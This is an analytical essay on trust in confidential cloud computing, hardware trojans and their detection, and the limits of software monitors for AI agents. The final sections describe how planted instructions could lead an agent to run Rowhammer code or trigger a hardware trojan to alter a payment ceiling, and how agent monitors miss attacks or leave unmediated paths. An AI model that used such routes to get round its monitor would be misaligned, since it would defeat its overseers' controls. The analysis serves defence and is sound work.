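Azure runs a Microsoft program called a paravisor inside the confidential virtual machine, beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft says it added the paravisor so that mostly unmodified operating systems could run there. The paravisor contains a virtual TPM, which measures the operating system. According to Microsoft, Azure certifies the virtual TPM's signing key, and the AMD or Intel chip signs a separate report that covers the paravisor and includes the public half of that key. A verifier can use that key to link the two signatures, but has to trust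 the paravisor to have measured the gateway correctly.

When Eisoldt and colleagues published their study in March 2025, Azure's paravisor was closed source, so customers couldn't reproduce its hash. Azure also requested the chip's report at start-up and stored it, and customers couldn't add a fresh nonce. Both problems seem to have become smaller. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the closed paravisor as the one Azure used before OpenHCL, an open-source replacement. In Microsoft's design document, as of July 2025, the chip's report includes a hash covering a 64-byte field for the customer's data, which appears to let the customer include a nonce. Customers who can read the source still need a reproducible build to check that it matches the hash.

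Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, as of June 2026, classifies Google's products by which supplier's technology takes the measurements. It calls machines with AMD's older SEV technology "software attested" because the AMD chip only encrypts memory, while virtual firmware and a virtual TPM that Google controls do the measuring and signing. It classes SEV-SNP as a hybrid because AMD's chip measures the launch and Google's virtual TPM records what loads afterwards. It classes Intel TDX as hardware attested because Intel's module stores all the measurements.

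| Service | Who vouches for the launch | Who records the hash of the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | Amazon's hypervisor |
| AWS with SEV-SNP | AMD | Amazon's virtual TPM, if the customer uses it |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | AMD or Intel | Microsoft's paravisor |
| Google with SEV | Google | Google's virtual TPM |
| Google with SEV-SNP | AMD | Google's virtual TPM |
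| Google with TDX | Intel | Google's virtual firmware starts the chain, using Intel's registers |

*Attestation*, an unsigned online guide, puts Google's TDX machines in its top class because the customer's software can request a report from the processor without a paravisor in between. Eisoldt and colleagues are more critical, because Google's virtual firmware was closed source and it begins the series of measurements in Intel's registers. If the firmware loaded a different gateway but recorded the approved hash, the result would still look correct, because Intel's module would store the false value without checking what was loaded.

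The stricter view is better for the payments company. The launch measurement includes a hash of Google's firmware, but the company can compare it only with a value Google has signed. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) argues that a verifier who doesn't want to trust the provider blindly must be able to check each link separately, preferably using open-source components.

Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers had to trust both the chip maker and the cloud provider in all five services they compared. The services can still protect a customer from a rogue employee or an intruder at the provider, but not from the provider acting as a company. For example, a single administrator who controls the hypervisor but can't sign firmware in Google's name will fail the check if he substitutes his own. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that having to trust both companies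 makes the services, strictly speaking, superfluous.

Fabricked forged attestation reports on unpatched AMD machines with control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware. Google's overview therefore goes too far when it says that somebody who controls the hypervisor can't forge a report.

The choice of verifier can make a company more dependent on its provider. On Azure, Microsoft's verification service checks the AMD report and issues a token, and Microsoft's key vault releases keys to whoever holds that token. If the payments company stored its bank credential there, Microsoft would supply the paravisor, check the report and hold the secret. The company could instead run its own verifier, which Azure permits, or use a third party's. Intel's service can check evidence from Azure machines, but to check the operating system it still relies on a key created by Microsoft's paravisor.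 Google's service compares evidence with approved values and policies that Google Cloud maintains.

### When the cloud operator designs the chip

Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. Their threat model trusts the vendor but not the provider, so it can't apply when they are the same company.

If a separate company makes the chip, a dishonest operator has to steal a key, find a flaw or get the chip maker's help to forge a signature. AMD has little reason to help Amazon deceive a payments company, and a great deal to lose if anyone finds out. An operator that designs its own security hardware doesn't need outside help, because it can change the design, certify the keys and enter the server room. The customer then has to rely on the operator's honesty, its internal controls and the damage that exposure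 would do to its business.

An independent chip maker adds only limited protection. On the AWS and Azure services, the customer depends on AMD or Intel for isolation and on the provider for the measurement of the gateway, so a failure at either company is enough to break the guarantee. Separating the chip maker from the provider would help more if customers could reproduce every measurement themselves, because the operator then couldn't substitute software without detection.

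An operator that uses its own hardware can also reduce the number of companies that have to get things right, and can repair a flaw without waiting for an outside supplier. It may still depend on some outside suppliers. Amazon, for example, still uses Intel and AMD processors in many of its servers.

Apple uses its own chips in the servers for Private Cloud Compute and tries to make up for the lack of an outside supplier by publishing its software measurements in a log. But no one can tell from the log whether Apple certifies only keys in genuine chips.

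### Court orders and cloud sovereignty

A company with honest, competent suppliers can still be exposed to the governments that regulate those suppliers. Eisoldt and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can compel a provider to disclose data on its servers, wherever those servers are. Confidential computing partly protects against this, because the provider can't hand over the contents of the gateway's memory if it can't read them.

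That answer depends on who can change the software. A provider under orders could sign a new version of its firmware or paravisor that copies data out of the virtual machine. The hash would change, but it also changes with every ordinary update, so a customer who can't read the source couldn't tell the two apart. An order to AMD would be even harder to detect, since AMD could give the altered firmware an acceptable version number.

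A government's power to demand this is a separate legal question from its power to demand stored data. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the case never settled how far such orders can go.

A European company could move its gateway from an American cloud to a German one. That would remove the American operator, but the processor, its firmware and its certificates would probably still come from an American chip maker.

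The French and German national cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, wrote in a joint statement on 17 November 2025 that relying on non-European technology "entails significant liabilities" for security, resilience and sovereignty (ANSSI and BSI, 2025). By April 2026, the BSI had introduced a set of cloud sovereignty criteria called C3A. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* reports that C3A builds on six of eight criteria from the European Commission's IT department. SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026) presents C3A as a move from debate to implementation. SAP has an interest in the subject because it works with Microsoft on Delos, a cloud for the German market.

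Attestation can address only part of this concern, because even a perfect report can't keep a service running if a foreign supplier stops delivering updates or a foreign government forbids it to deliver them. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* covers an industry association's complaint that C3A's demanding rules on storing source code favour large projects built on American technology, such as Delos, over smaller European firms. The association is an interested party, but it identifies a real difficulty. A European operator with a copy of the source could inspect and perhaps maintain the cloud software, but it couldn't sign new firmware for an AMD or Intel processor.

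DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a resolution of the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, disputes the general advertising claim that confidential computing keeps data secret even from the cloud operator, who has physical access to the machines. It also objects that vendors use the term for different things, from encrypting memory to merely restricting access to part of it. TEE.fail and DDRop have since strongly supported the authorities' doubts about physical access.

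German practice isn't uniform, though. Eisoldt and colleagues note that gematik, which sets requirements for digital health services, requires trusted execution environments in several of them, including electronic patient records. It aims for "provider exclusion", which means that technical measures must stop the infrastructure provider from profiling users or reaching their cryptographic keys. The evidence from AWS, Azure and Google suggests that an ordinary confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider doesn't achieve this alone.

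### China's allegations about the H20

People can suspect a supplier's government without any evidence of a flaw in the hardware. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed to meet US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

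Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer later said they had no kill switches either, and argued against building them. The regulator published no suspicious code, circuit analysis or repeatable test with its allegations.

Without such evidence, the specific claim about the H20 deserves little weight. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia whatever the facts were. Nvidia's denial isn't proof either, since the company had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

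A signed report from an H20 couldn't have settled the accusation that Nvidia had hidden a function in the chip. Nvidia certifies the GPU's identity key and publishes the expected measurements, so a Chinese customer checking the report would still be relying on the accused company. Finding a function hidden in the circuits would require examining the chip itself.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different kinds of trust. Nvidia's statement was about its honesty regarding chips it had already sold, while the regulator's reference to American lawmakers was about what Washington might force Nvidia to do next. A company can tell the truth about the chips it has sold and still be unable to promise anything about what a government might later make it do.

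The same difficulty would affect an arms-control agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips, and lists untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" of relying on features inside the chips.

### US proposals for chip location checks

The lawmakers' idea has since come close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the bill didn't specify how manufacturers should track chips. One popular proposal combines timing checks, like those Alpay and Alpay tried, with cryptographic proof of the GPU's identity. The US government would then check customers partly by using the same keys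 that help customers check cloud providers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but news reports differed on what it required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from a different House committee that supported the bill, said it required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) said the bill didn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing business security practices could count as a chip security mechanism.

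By November, the Senate had put the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports into its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final text.

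As of 4 December 2026, the act wasn't law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances look good. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

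According to Eastland, the current text directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring might not require any change to the chip. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence program, which can show US government auditors where the chips are.

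This shows how quickly political pressure can change the terms on which a supplier does business, even before a law requires it. It doesn't show that the Chinese regulator was right about the H20, because the regulator had alleged a hidden risk in the chip, whereas Nvidia announced the tracking openly and supplies it as software that customers must install. If the payments company rented its GPU from one of those neoclouds, it would have to rely on Nvidia's assurance that the software collects only what the audits need.

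## How far a chip can be checked for hidden changes

A customer who doubts a chip maker's word could, in principle, open the chip and inspect it. If inspection worked well enough, it could do what attestation can't and replace some of the trust that customers now place in the companies behind the layers below the attestation floor.

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip. For example, somebody could alter the circuit that keeps the hypervisor out of the gateway's memory, so that a secret sequence of instructions switches the protection off. The signing key would still be genuine, the firmware would still be the right version, and the gateway's code would still have the approved hash, so the processor would sign a report that passes all five of the verifier's checks.

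The manufacturer's certificates authenticate the key but not the circuits around it. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post by the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, describes such supply-chain problems as the biggest obstacle to a new generation of secure hardware.

According to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Researchers created all the trojans described below. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance, since a good trojan is hard to find. But a thief who can attack the payments gateway with $159 worth of parts has little reason to corrupt a chip factory. A trojan makes more sense for a government that wants secret access to many machines for years.

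### Where a change can enter

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) outlines how a chip is made. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code. Software tools turn the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, which gives the exact position and shape of every part. The foundry makes the chip from the layout.

A rogue engineer, or a vendor that supplies a ready-made block, might insert a hidden change at the design stage. The change then goes into the layout file and every chip made from the design, so an inspector who compares a finished chip with that file will find that they match.

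An attacker at the fabrication stage starts from the finished layout. In the threat model that Yang and colleagues use, this attacker can't enlarge the chip or move its existing parts, but can alter circuits or add new ones in the gaps. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single employee with access to the layout files could make the change, as could an outsider who intercepts the files on the way to the foundry.

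A packager could leave the silicon exactly as its designers intended but add a component that taps the wires between pieces of silicon. A packager could also put a different piece of silicon into a few chosen units. Comparing an untouched piece of silicon with its layout wouldn't reveal either change, so an inspector also has to examine the package, preferably that of the particular chip the customer will use.

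### How small a change can be

Chip makers give silicon its electrical properties by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could build a trojan without adding circuitry, just by changing the dopants in existing transistors. The wiring still looked normal. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier quotes in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, the changes resist detection by detailed optical inspection and by comparison with a known-good chip.

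One of their two targets was a circuit derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A weakened generator could let an attacker guess the payments gateway's private key and decrypt the bank credential, and the attestation report would still be valid.

Yang and colleagues explain that a dopant change in effect fixes a transistor's input at 0 or 1, which makes it hard for an attacker to build a trigger, the condition that activates a trojan. A trojan without a good trigger is active all the time, including when the manufacturer tests the chip.

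Yang and colleagues' own trojan, A2, has a trigger but still needs only one added gate. Earlier triggers counted events with ordinary digital logic, which took hundreds of gates. A2 uses a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire changes value, and the charge slowly leaks away. Normal programs rarely make that wire change, so the capacitor stays almost empty. An attacker's program makes the wire change rapidly until the capacitor is full, and the circuit then switches on the processor's privilege bit.

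That bit does the same job as the privileged state bit in Saltzer and Schroeder's design, but with A2 an ordinary program can turn it on without handing control to the supervisor. The researchers had a processor manufactured with the trojan inside, and the attack worked on the chips. A varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger it.

Dorschel and colleagues describe a hidden change that adds nothing to the chip. Chip designers assemble most digital logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits in a library that the foundry supplies. An XOR cell, for example, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. In some libraries the two cells look identical under an electron microscope, at least from the back of the chip. An attacker can swap one for the other without moving any wires.

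The researchers tried this on Ibex, an open-source processor core. Three swaps in a version for a 65-nanometre manufacturing process, or two in a version for the newer 28-nanometre process, made the core treat every program as fully privileged. They checked the altered designs only in simulation. This trojan is always on, so anyone who tested whether an ordinary program could reach protected memory would notice it. Dorschel and colleagues say adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

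### What the detection methods miss

| Method | What it examines | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | The code or netlist | Anything changed afterwards |
| Functional testing | The finished chip's outputs | Trojans that wait for a rare trigger |
| Side-channel comparison | Power use, timing or emissions | Small changes, and any change the reference chip shares |
| Imaging | The chip's physical structure | Look-alike parts, and chips nobody has imaged |

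Functional testing can't find a well-hidden trigger because there are too many possible inputs. If a trojan activates only when it receives one particular 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers to try, which would take roughly 10²² years at a billion tests a second. Testing is still worthwhile because it is cheap and catches crude changes, such as the swaps in the Ibex core.

Side-channel comparison can detect a trojan without triggering it. Extra circuitry uses a little power and may slow nearby signals, so the tester compares the suspect chip's power use and signal delays with those of a good chip. Yang and colleagues say this works well for large trojans in simple circuits where the tester can try every input. It works less well on a processor, because no two chips are exactly alike, even from the same factory, and this normal variation can hide a single added gate.

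The method also needs a known-good chip, often called a golden chip, as a reference. If an attacker has altered the layout file, every chip from the production run contains the trojan, including the reference, so the tester would be comparing one altered chip with another. Someone therefore has to check the reference by other means, most directly by taking apart and photographing chips from the same batch.

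Imaging a chip in enough detail to find hidden changes usually destroys it, because the chip is ground or etched down and put under a scanning electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-rays can avoid this damage, but so far only with a particle accelerator as the source, while infrared imaging shows less detail. The payments company can't destroy the processor that will run its gateway, so it has to rely on a sample and assume that its own chip is the same.

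How safe that assumption is depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If a fraction f of a large batch contains the trojan, and an inspector destroys n chips chosen at random and examines each perfectly, the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If every chip is altered, inspecting a single sample is enough. If one chip in a thousand is altered, destroying ten to inspect them gives about a 1 percent chance of finding an altered one, and destroying a hundred gives about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on a foundry's general output, but it is unlikely to catch someone who swaps a few chips meant for a particular customer.

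Outsiders also have trouble verifying the result. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on Flashbots' forum, considers an inspector who claims to have found a trojan in a chip that the inspection destroyed. The inspector could stop halfway and keep the remains as proof, but would then have to show which chip they came from. The discussion ended without a workable protocol.

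### The "Red Team vs. Blue Team" study

The best public test of imaging comes from Puschner, Moos and colleagues, who presented it at a security conference in May 2023. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they had four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations, along with the design files. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files. The others then tried to find the differences between the chips and the files, without knowing what to look for or where.

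The team took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers of the chips and used software to compare each standard cell with the one in the file. The software found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. It also flagged about 500 unchanged cells, out of more than 1.5 million.

That is one false alarm for every 3,000 cells, which Puschner called very good. It is manageable for chips of this size, since a person can look at 500 images in a day or two. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Current server processors and AI chips are also several generations beyond 28 nanometres, so the study's weakest result is the most relevant to the payments company.

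The researchers hoped that a cleaner laboratory and better microscopes would help with the smallest chip. They published their images and files, which Dorschel and colleagues used to test whether image quality was the problem.

Their method looks at vias, the small metal plugs that connect one layer of a chip to the next and appear as bright dots in the images. It combines up to 50 images of each type of cell, which removes most of the dust and noise, and then compares the positions of the dots:

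similarity = matching vias ÷ all via positions in the two cells

If two cells have 16 via positions between them and 12 coincide, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the method can't tell the cells apart, however clean the image is. The researchers compared only cells of equal width that do different things, because those are the cells an attacker could swap.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre one. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with a score of 1, the 90 and 40-nanometre libraries had one pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pairs scored 0.97. So the 28-nanometre cells do look more alike, and a better microscope of the same kind wouldn't fix that. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue in more advanced chips. This is plausible because tighter packing forces cells into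 more regular patterns, but the study included only one 28-nanometre library.

They also ran their method on the 24 changes in the 2023 study that swapped one standard cell for another:

| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
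| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every change, including the three swaps that the earlier one missed. The paper claims fewer false alarms in three of the four generations, but its own figures show an improvement in only two. At 65 nanometres, bright flaws in the images looked like vias and caused thousands of false alarms.

A perfect score on this test is weak evidence that the method would catch a skilled attacker, because the 2023 team chose its swaps without looking for cells that resemble each other. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the most similar pairs, their method failed on those with identical via patterns. Imaging that makes dopants visible could distinguish some of these cells and might also expose Becker and colleagues' trojans, but the researchers expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

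The chip's designer has an easier defence, which is to have the design software avoid the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs. An attacker could still use those cells, but each one would stand out because nothing in the approved design looks like it. Avoiding them made the Ibex design only 0.013 percent larger and increased its power use by 0.022 percent, so there is little reason to leave such cells in a security chip. The payments company can't make this choice, though, and has no easy way to learn whether its processor's designer did.

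Other researchers have tried to make layouts harder to alter. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, regard full inspection of a finished chip as infeasible. Their tool takes a finished layout and a list of known attacks and counts the ways an attacker could fit each attack into it. A designer can then, for example, fill the gaps that a trojan like A2 would need.

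*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a competition in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to secure chip layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts looked for ways to insert trojans. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit. The competition took place entirely before fabrication, so it measured how hard a trojan is to insert but didn't test whether anyone could find one in a finished chip.

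### Detectors that learn from design files

Machine learning has improved the analysis of chip designs, and some researchers now use language models to read hardware code much as they read software. A high score for such a detector means little unless it is clear where the examples came from and at what stage the trojan entered.

*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) presents a learned detector that isn't a language model. The detector rewrites a netlist using only two-input AND gates and marks the connections that invert a signal. A model then learns which connection patterns are common in that design and scores each connection. A trigger tends to join a rarely active signal to busy arithmetic circuits in an unusual way, so its gates should rank near the top of a list for a person to inspect.

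The researchers tested their detector on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted trojans, and on eleven larger designs, and they report a clear separation between trojan gates and normal ones. The largest design had 9.87 million nodes, while the researchers say modern chips have hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates. They add that many earlier detectors needed labelled examples, which are scarce, and often failed to generalise to new designs.

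Trust-Hub's circuits are public, so a language model's training data may include them or discussions of them. The model could then recognise a familiar example without being able to find a new trojan. In a convincing test, people trying to evade the model would write trojans after its training ended and place them in designs of realistic size.

Even a perfect result on that test would apply only to design files. *ADVERSARIAL* assumes that the attacker doesn't touch the physical layout or the transistors. A2, the dopant changes and the swapped cells all enter after the netlist is finished, so they don't appear in the file the detector reads. A language model that reads hardware code has the same limit. It could help AMD check a block bought from another company, but the payments company can't use it to check what the foundry did.

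### Combining methods, and paying for them where it matters

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks and countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks reserved for chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral outside authorities would do the verifying, and companies would share manufacturing data in ways that protect their trade secrets. One aim is a system that rival countries could use in agreements on AI.

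Design analysis can find a trojan that was already in the layout file, which imaging can't, and imaging can find one that the foundry added. Combining methods therefore helps, but less than their individual miss rates suggest. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of trojans would together miss only 1 percent if their failures were unrelated, but a capable attacker makes the failures coincide. A trojan made of look-alike cells with a rare trigger would leave the design file clean, stay inactive in tests and look normal under the microscope. Nobody has demonstrated such a trojan in silicon, but nothing in the published work rules it out.

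The US military already grades its chips in a similar way. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), defines three levels of assurance for custom chips and for chips that a customer can reconfigure. The NSA explained when it released the document that the level depends on how much the nation would be harmed if the whole system failed or was subverted, and on how critical the chip is to that system.

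NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports dated 25 August 2026 on custom chips: a catalogue of threats and a set of practices for the first assurance level. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue has 18 categories of threat and that two more reports on assurance levels will follow.

A military programme that orders a custom chip can set conditions for its design and manufacture, an advantage cloud customers lack because rented servers use standard processors. The same processor model might run a video game in one server and the payments gateway in another, so its maker would have to check every unit to the standard of the most sensitive use or sell a separately inspected version at a higher price. The payments company alone is too small a customer to demand either, but banks, governments and AI developers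 together might be large enough.

The outside authorities that Ilhan and colleagues describe would also need access to layouts and production records that chip makers guard closely, and customers would have to trust those authorities. That could still be better than trusting the chip maker, since an inspector who doesn't sell the chip has less reason to hide a problem.

### What open designs make checkable

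Some companies have published open-source designs for the root of trust, the component at the bottom of the stack. The non-profit company lowRISC manages one of these, OpenTitan, with Google and other partners. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed another, Caliptra, which a maker can build into a larger processor or GPU. Caliptra measures the first firmware that the chip loads and protects the keys that identify the device.

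The payments company has to accept the maker's description of a closed root of trust. If the design is open, anyone can read the code for the circuits and the start-up program, simulate it, search it for trojans or try to prove that it has certain properties. Outsiders may also find accidental flaws, which have caused far more known problems than trojans have.

Customers can't check a chip against its published code the way they can check software with a reproducible build. A chip has no hash of its own circuits, and turning the code into silicon usually involves commercial design tools and a confidential cell library from the foundry. Customers also can't tell from the published code whether the factory kept copies of the keys it put into each chip.

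OpenTitan uses Ibex, the core that Dorschel and colleagues altered. Their cell swaps changed only the layout, so the public source code would have been the same with or without the trojan. Openness may even help an attacker at the foundry, since Yang and colleagues note that a public specification makes it easier to work out which wires to attack. The advantage is modest, because the foundry already has the complete layout and could study that instead.

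Caliptra also covers only a small part of the chip. If a future AMD processor used it, the payments company could examine the published design of the block that takes the first measurements. But the circuits that encrypt the gateway's memory and keep the hypervisor out would still be AMD's closed design, and the foundry would make them on the same piece of silicon as Caliptra.

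## What a mediation layer can enforce on hardware it cannot verify

Even with an open root of trust, the payments company would be running its gateway on circuits that almost nobody outside the chip maker and the foundry has examined. A short argument shows what this means for any monitor, or mediation layer, that has to run on such a machine:

1. A monitor's verdict takes effect only if the hardware carries it out.
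2. Whatever the monitor learns about its own machine, it learns through that machine.
3. A faulty machine could therefore pass all the monitor's tests and still ignore its verdicts.
4. So anything the monitor guarantees is conditional on the hardware.

The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't make software enforcement useless or show that the hardware is likely to fail. How much it matters depends on who is attacking and what they can access.

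### From a verdict to a payment

Suppose the agent asks to pay 900,000 euros and the ceiling is 1,000. The gateway's code loads both numbers, the processor compares them, and a conditional jump leads either to the instructions that refuse the payment or to the ones that contact the bank. The processor's circuits determine which way the jump goes, even if the code specifies the other way. StackWarp showed that an attacker can exploit this on real processors by making a virtual machine continue at the wrong point in its code.

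*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for high-risk agent actions, such as bank transfers, that separates approving an action from executing it. When the policy check allows a transfer, it records the decision but moves no money. A later step can use that record to issue a grant for that one transfer. The grant's status changes from "issued" to "consumed" when somebody redeems it, so it should work only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to redeem the same grant ran at the same time, and exactly one succeeded.

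That is good evidence that the software handles simultaneous requests properly on a working machine. But the test program kept its grants in memory, and a DDRop board can drop selected memory writes. If it dropped the write that changed "issued" to "consumed", the next read would return "issued", and the gateway could pay the same invoice twice. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, acknowledge that faithful execution depends on assumptions about the deployment, and that a decision to allow an action doesn't by itself show that the action depended on the decision.

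A well-designed monitor can fail safely when something it depends on stops working. *Governed MCP* describes a gateway that denies every tool call if the model it uses to judge them is unavailable. The payments gateway also fails safely if its processor stops, because no payment can go out until a working gateway presents the bank credential. Refusing by default doesn't protect against a processor that keeps running but does the wrong thing, because the processor also has to execute the refusal code correctly.

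### What the gateway can learn about its own machine

Suppose the company's engineers add a self-test to detect dropped writes. After each payment, the gateway writes the new daily total to memory, reads it back and compares the two. The test would probably pass on a machine with a DDRop board, because the processor keeps recently written data in its cache and the gateway would read the correct total from there. The processor would send the total to the memory module later, and the board could drop it then.

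The engineers could force the test to read from the memory module itself. An attacker who knew this could let the test's writes through and drop other writes. The gateway's tests and the code that decides whether they have passed use the same processor, memory and wires as its payments.

Attestation moves the checking to another computer, which helps a great deal against someone who has changed the software. But the evidence still comes from the machine being checked, whose processor takes and signs the measurements. In the Fabricked attack, genuine firmware signed a false measurement.

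The company can still learn about the hardware from other sources. It can compare the bank's statement with the gateway's log, time the server's replies, or pay a laboratory to take apart a chip from the same batch. A payment of 900,000 euros that goes through will appear on the bank's statement whatever the server reports. These checks don't change the narrower claim about the monitor, and many of them have limits of their own. The statement shows a payment only after the money has gone, and the laboratory's chip isn't the one in the server.

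### Whether a faulty machine could pass every test

For any fixed list of tests, one can describe a machine that passes them all but gives a wrong answer to something else, though such a machine may be very expensive or impossible to build.

The difficulty of detecting a fault depends largely on whether the machine can tell a test from a real payment. Suppose the company makes up forbidden payment orders that look like real ones, submits them at random times, and asks the bank whether any arrived. If a fault lets through one forbidden payment in 1,000, the machine has about a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 such tests and about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000. These tests soon expose a random fault, but they almost never expose one with a secret trigger, because the made-up orders will practically never contain that trigger.

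A sabotaged chip can let an attacker change the gateway's payment ceiling, even though its circuits are finished long before anyone writes the gateway's code. The circuits can't contain a function that recognises this particular ceiling, but they only need to give the attacker's program full privileges. The A2 trojan does this for a program that triggers it, and ordinary test programs didn't set it off. The attacker's program can then find the ceiling and change it.

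A processor could pass its tests and then bypass a monitor's decisions, and researchers have come close to building one that does. For most attackers, though, using a memory board would cost far less.

### When the adversary is the agent

Most companies that deploy an agent have more reason to worry about the agent than about AMD or Intel. An agent that has read a planted email can't change a processor's design, and monitors make many mistakes even when the hardware works. In *Governed MCP*'s main test, the gateway let through 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones.

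*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a monitor that can postpone its decision. On a standard set of planted-instruction attacks, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. On another set, where the attacker kept rewriting the instructions to get past the defence, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The chance that a given server contains a hidden trojan is probably far lower than any of these failure rates, so a company with limited time should check its payment rules first.

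The argument also applies to every other computer, including the bank's own, and people still rely on those, so it is no special reason to distrust agent monitors.

But many agents can write and run programs, so they aren't as separate from the hardware as this reply implies. For example, a program can exploit a weakness in memory chips called Rowhammer. A program that reads certain rows of memory fast enough can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even though the operating system doesn't let it access those rows. In 2015, researchers at Google used such flips to give an ordinary program control of the operating system on some laptops.

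If the agent's programs run on the same server as an ordinary, unencrypted gateway, one of them could flip a bit and change the payment ceiling without the agent submitting a forbidden payment. A planted document could supply the program and a plausible reason to run it, so the agent wouldn't have to invent the attack. A planted program could also trigger a hardware trojan like A2.

A confidential virtual machine should make Rowhammer harder to use. The processor encrypts memory in blocks, so flipping one bit scrambles the whole block when it is decrypted, and the attacker can't choose the result. The company can also run the agent's programs on a different physical server from the gateway. This costs little and removes the agent's most direct route to the gateway's memory, although other customers' programs may still share the gateway's server.

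### What recent agent monitors assume

A company choosing a monitor needs to know which of these failures the monitor's guarantee covers. This is clearer in some designs published in 2026 than in others, and most cover the software in more detail than the processor.

*Governed MCP* withdrew its claim of full coverage because its gateway mediated only 43 of the 59 paths from agents and other programs into the system. Ten of the other 16 need no check, because they only read descriptive information or don't reach anything the gateway protects. The remaining six can store or fetch data and send or receive messages without a check, so a program that uses one of them bypasses the gateway even on perfect hardware.

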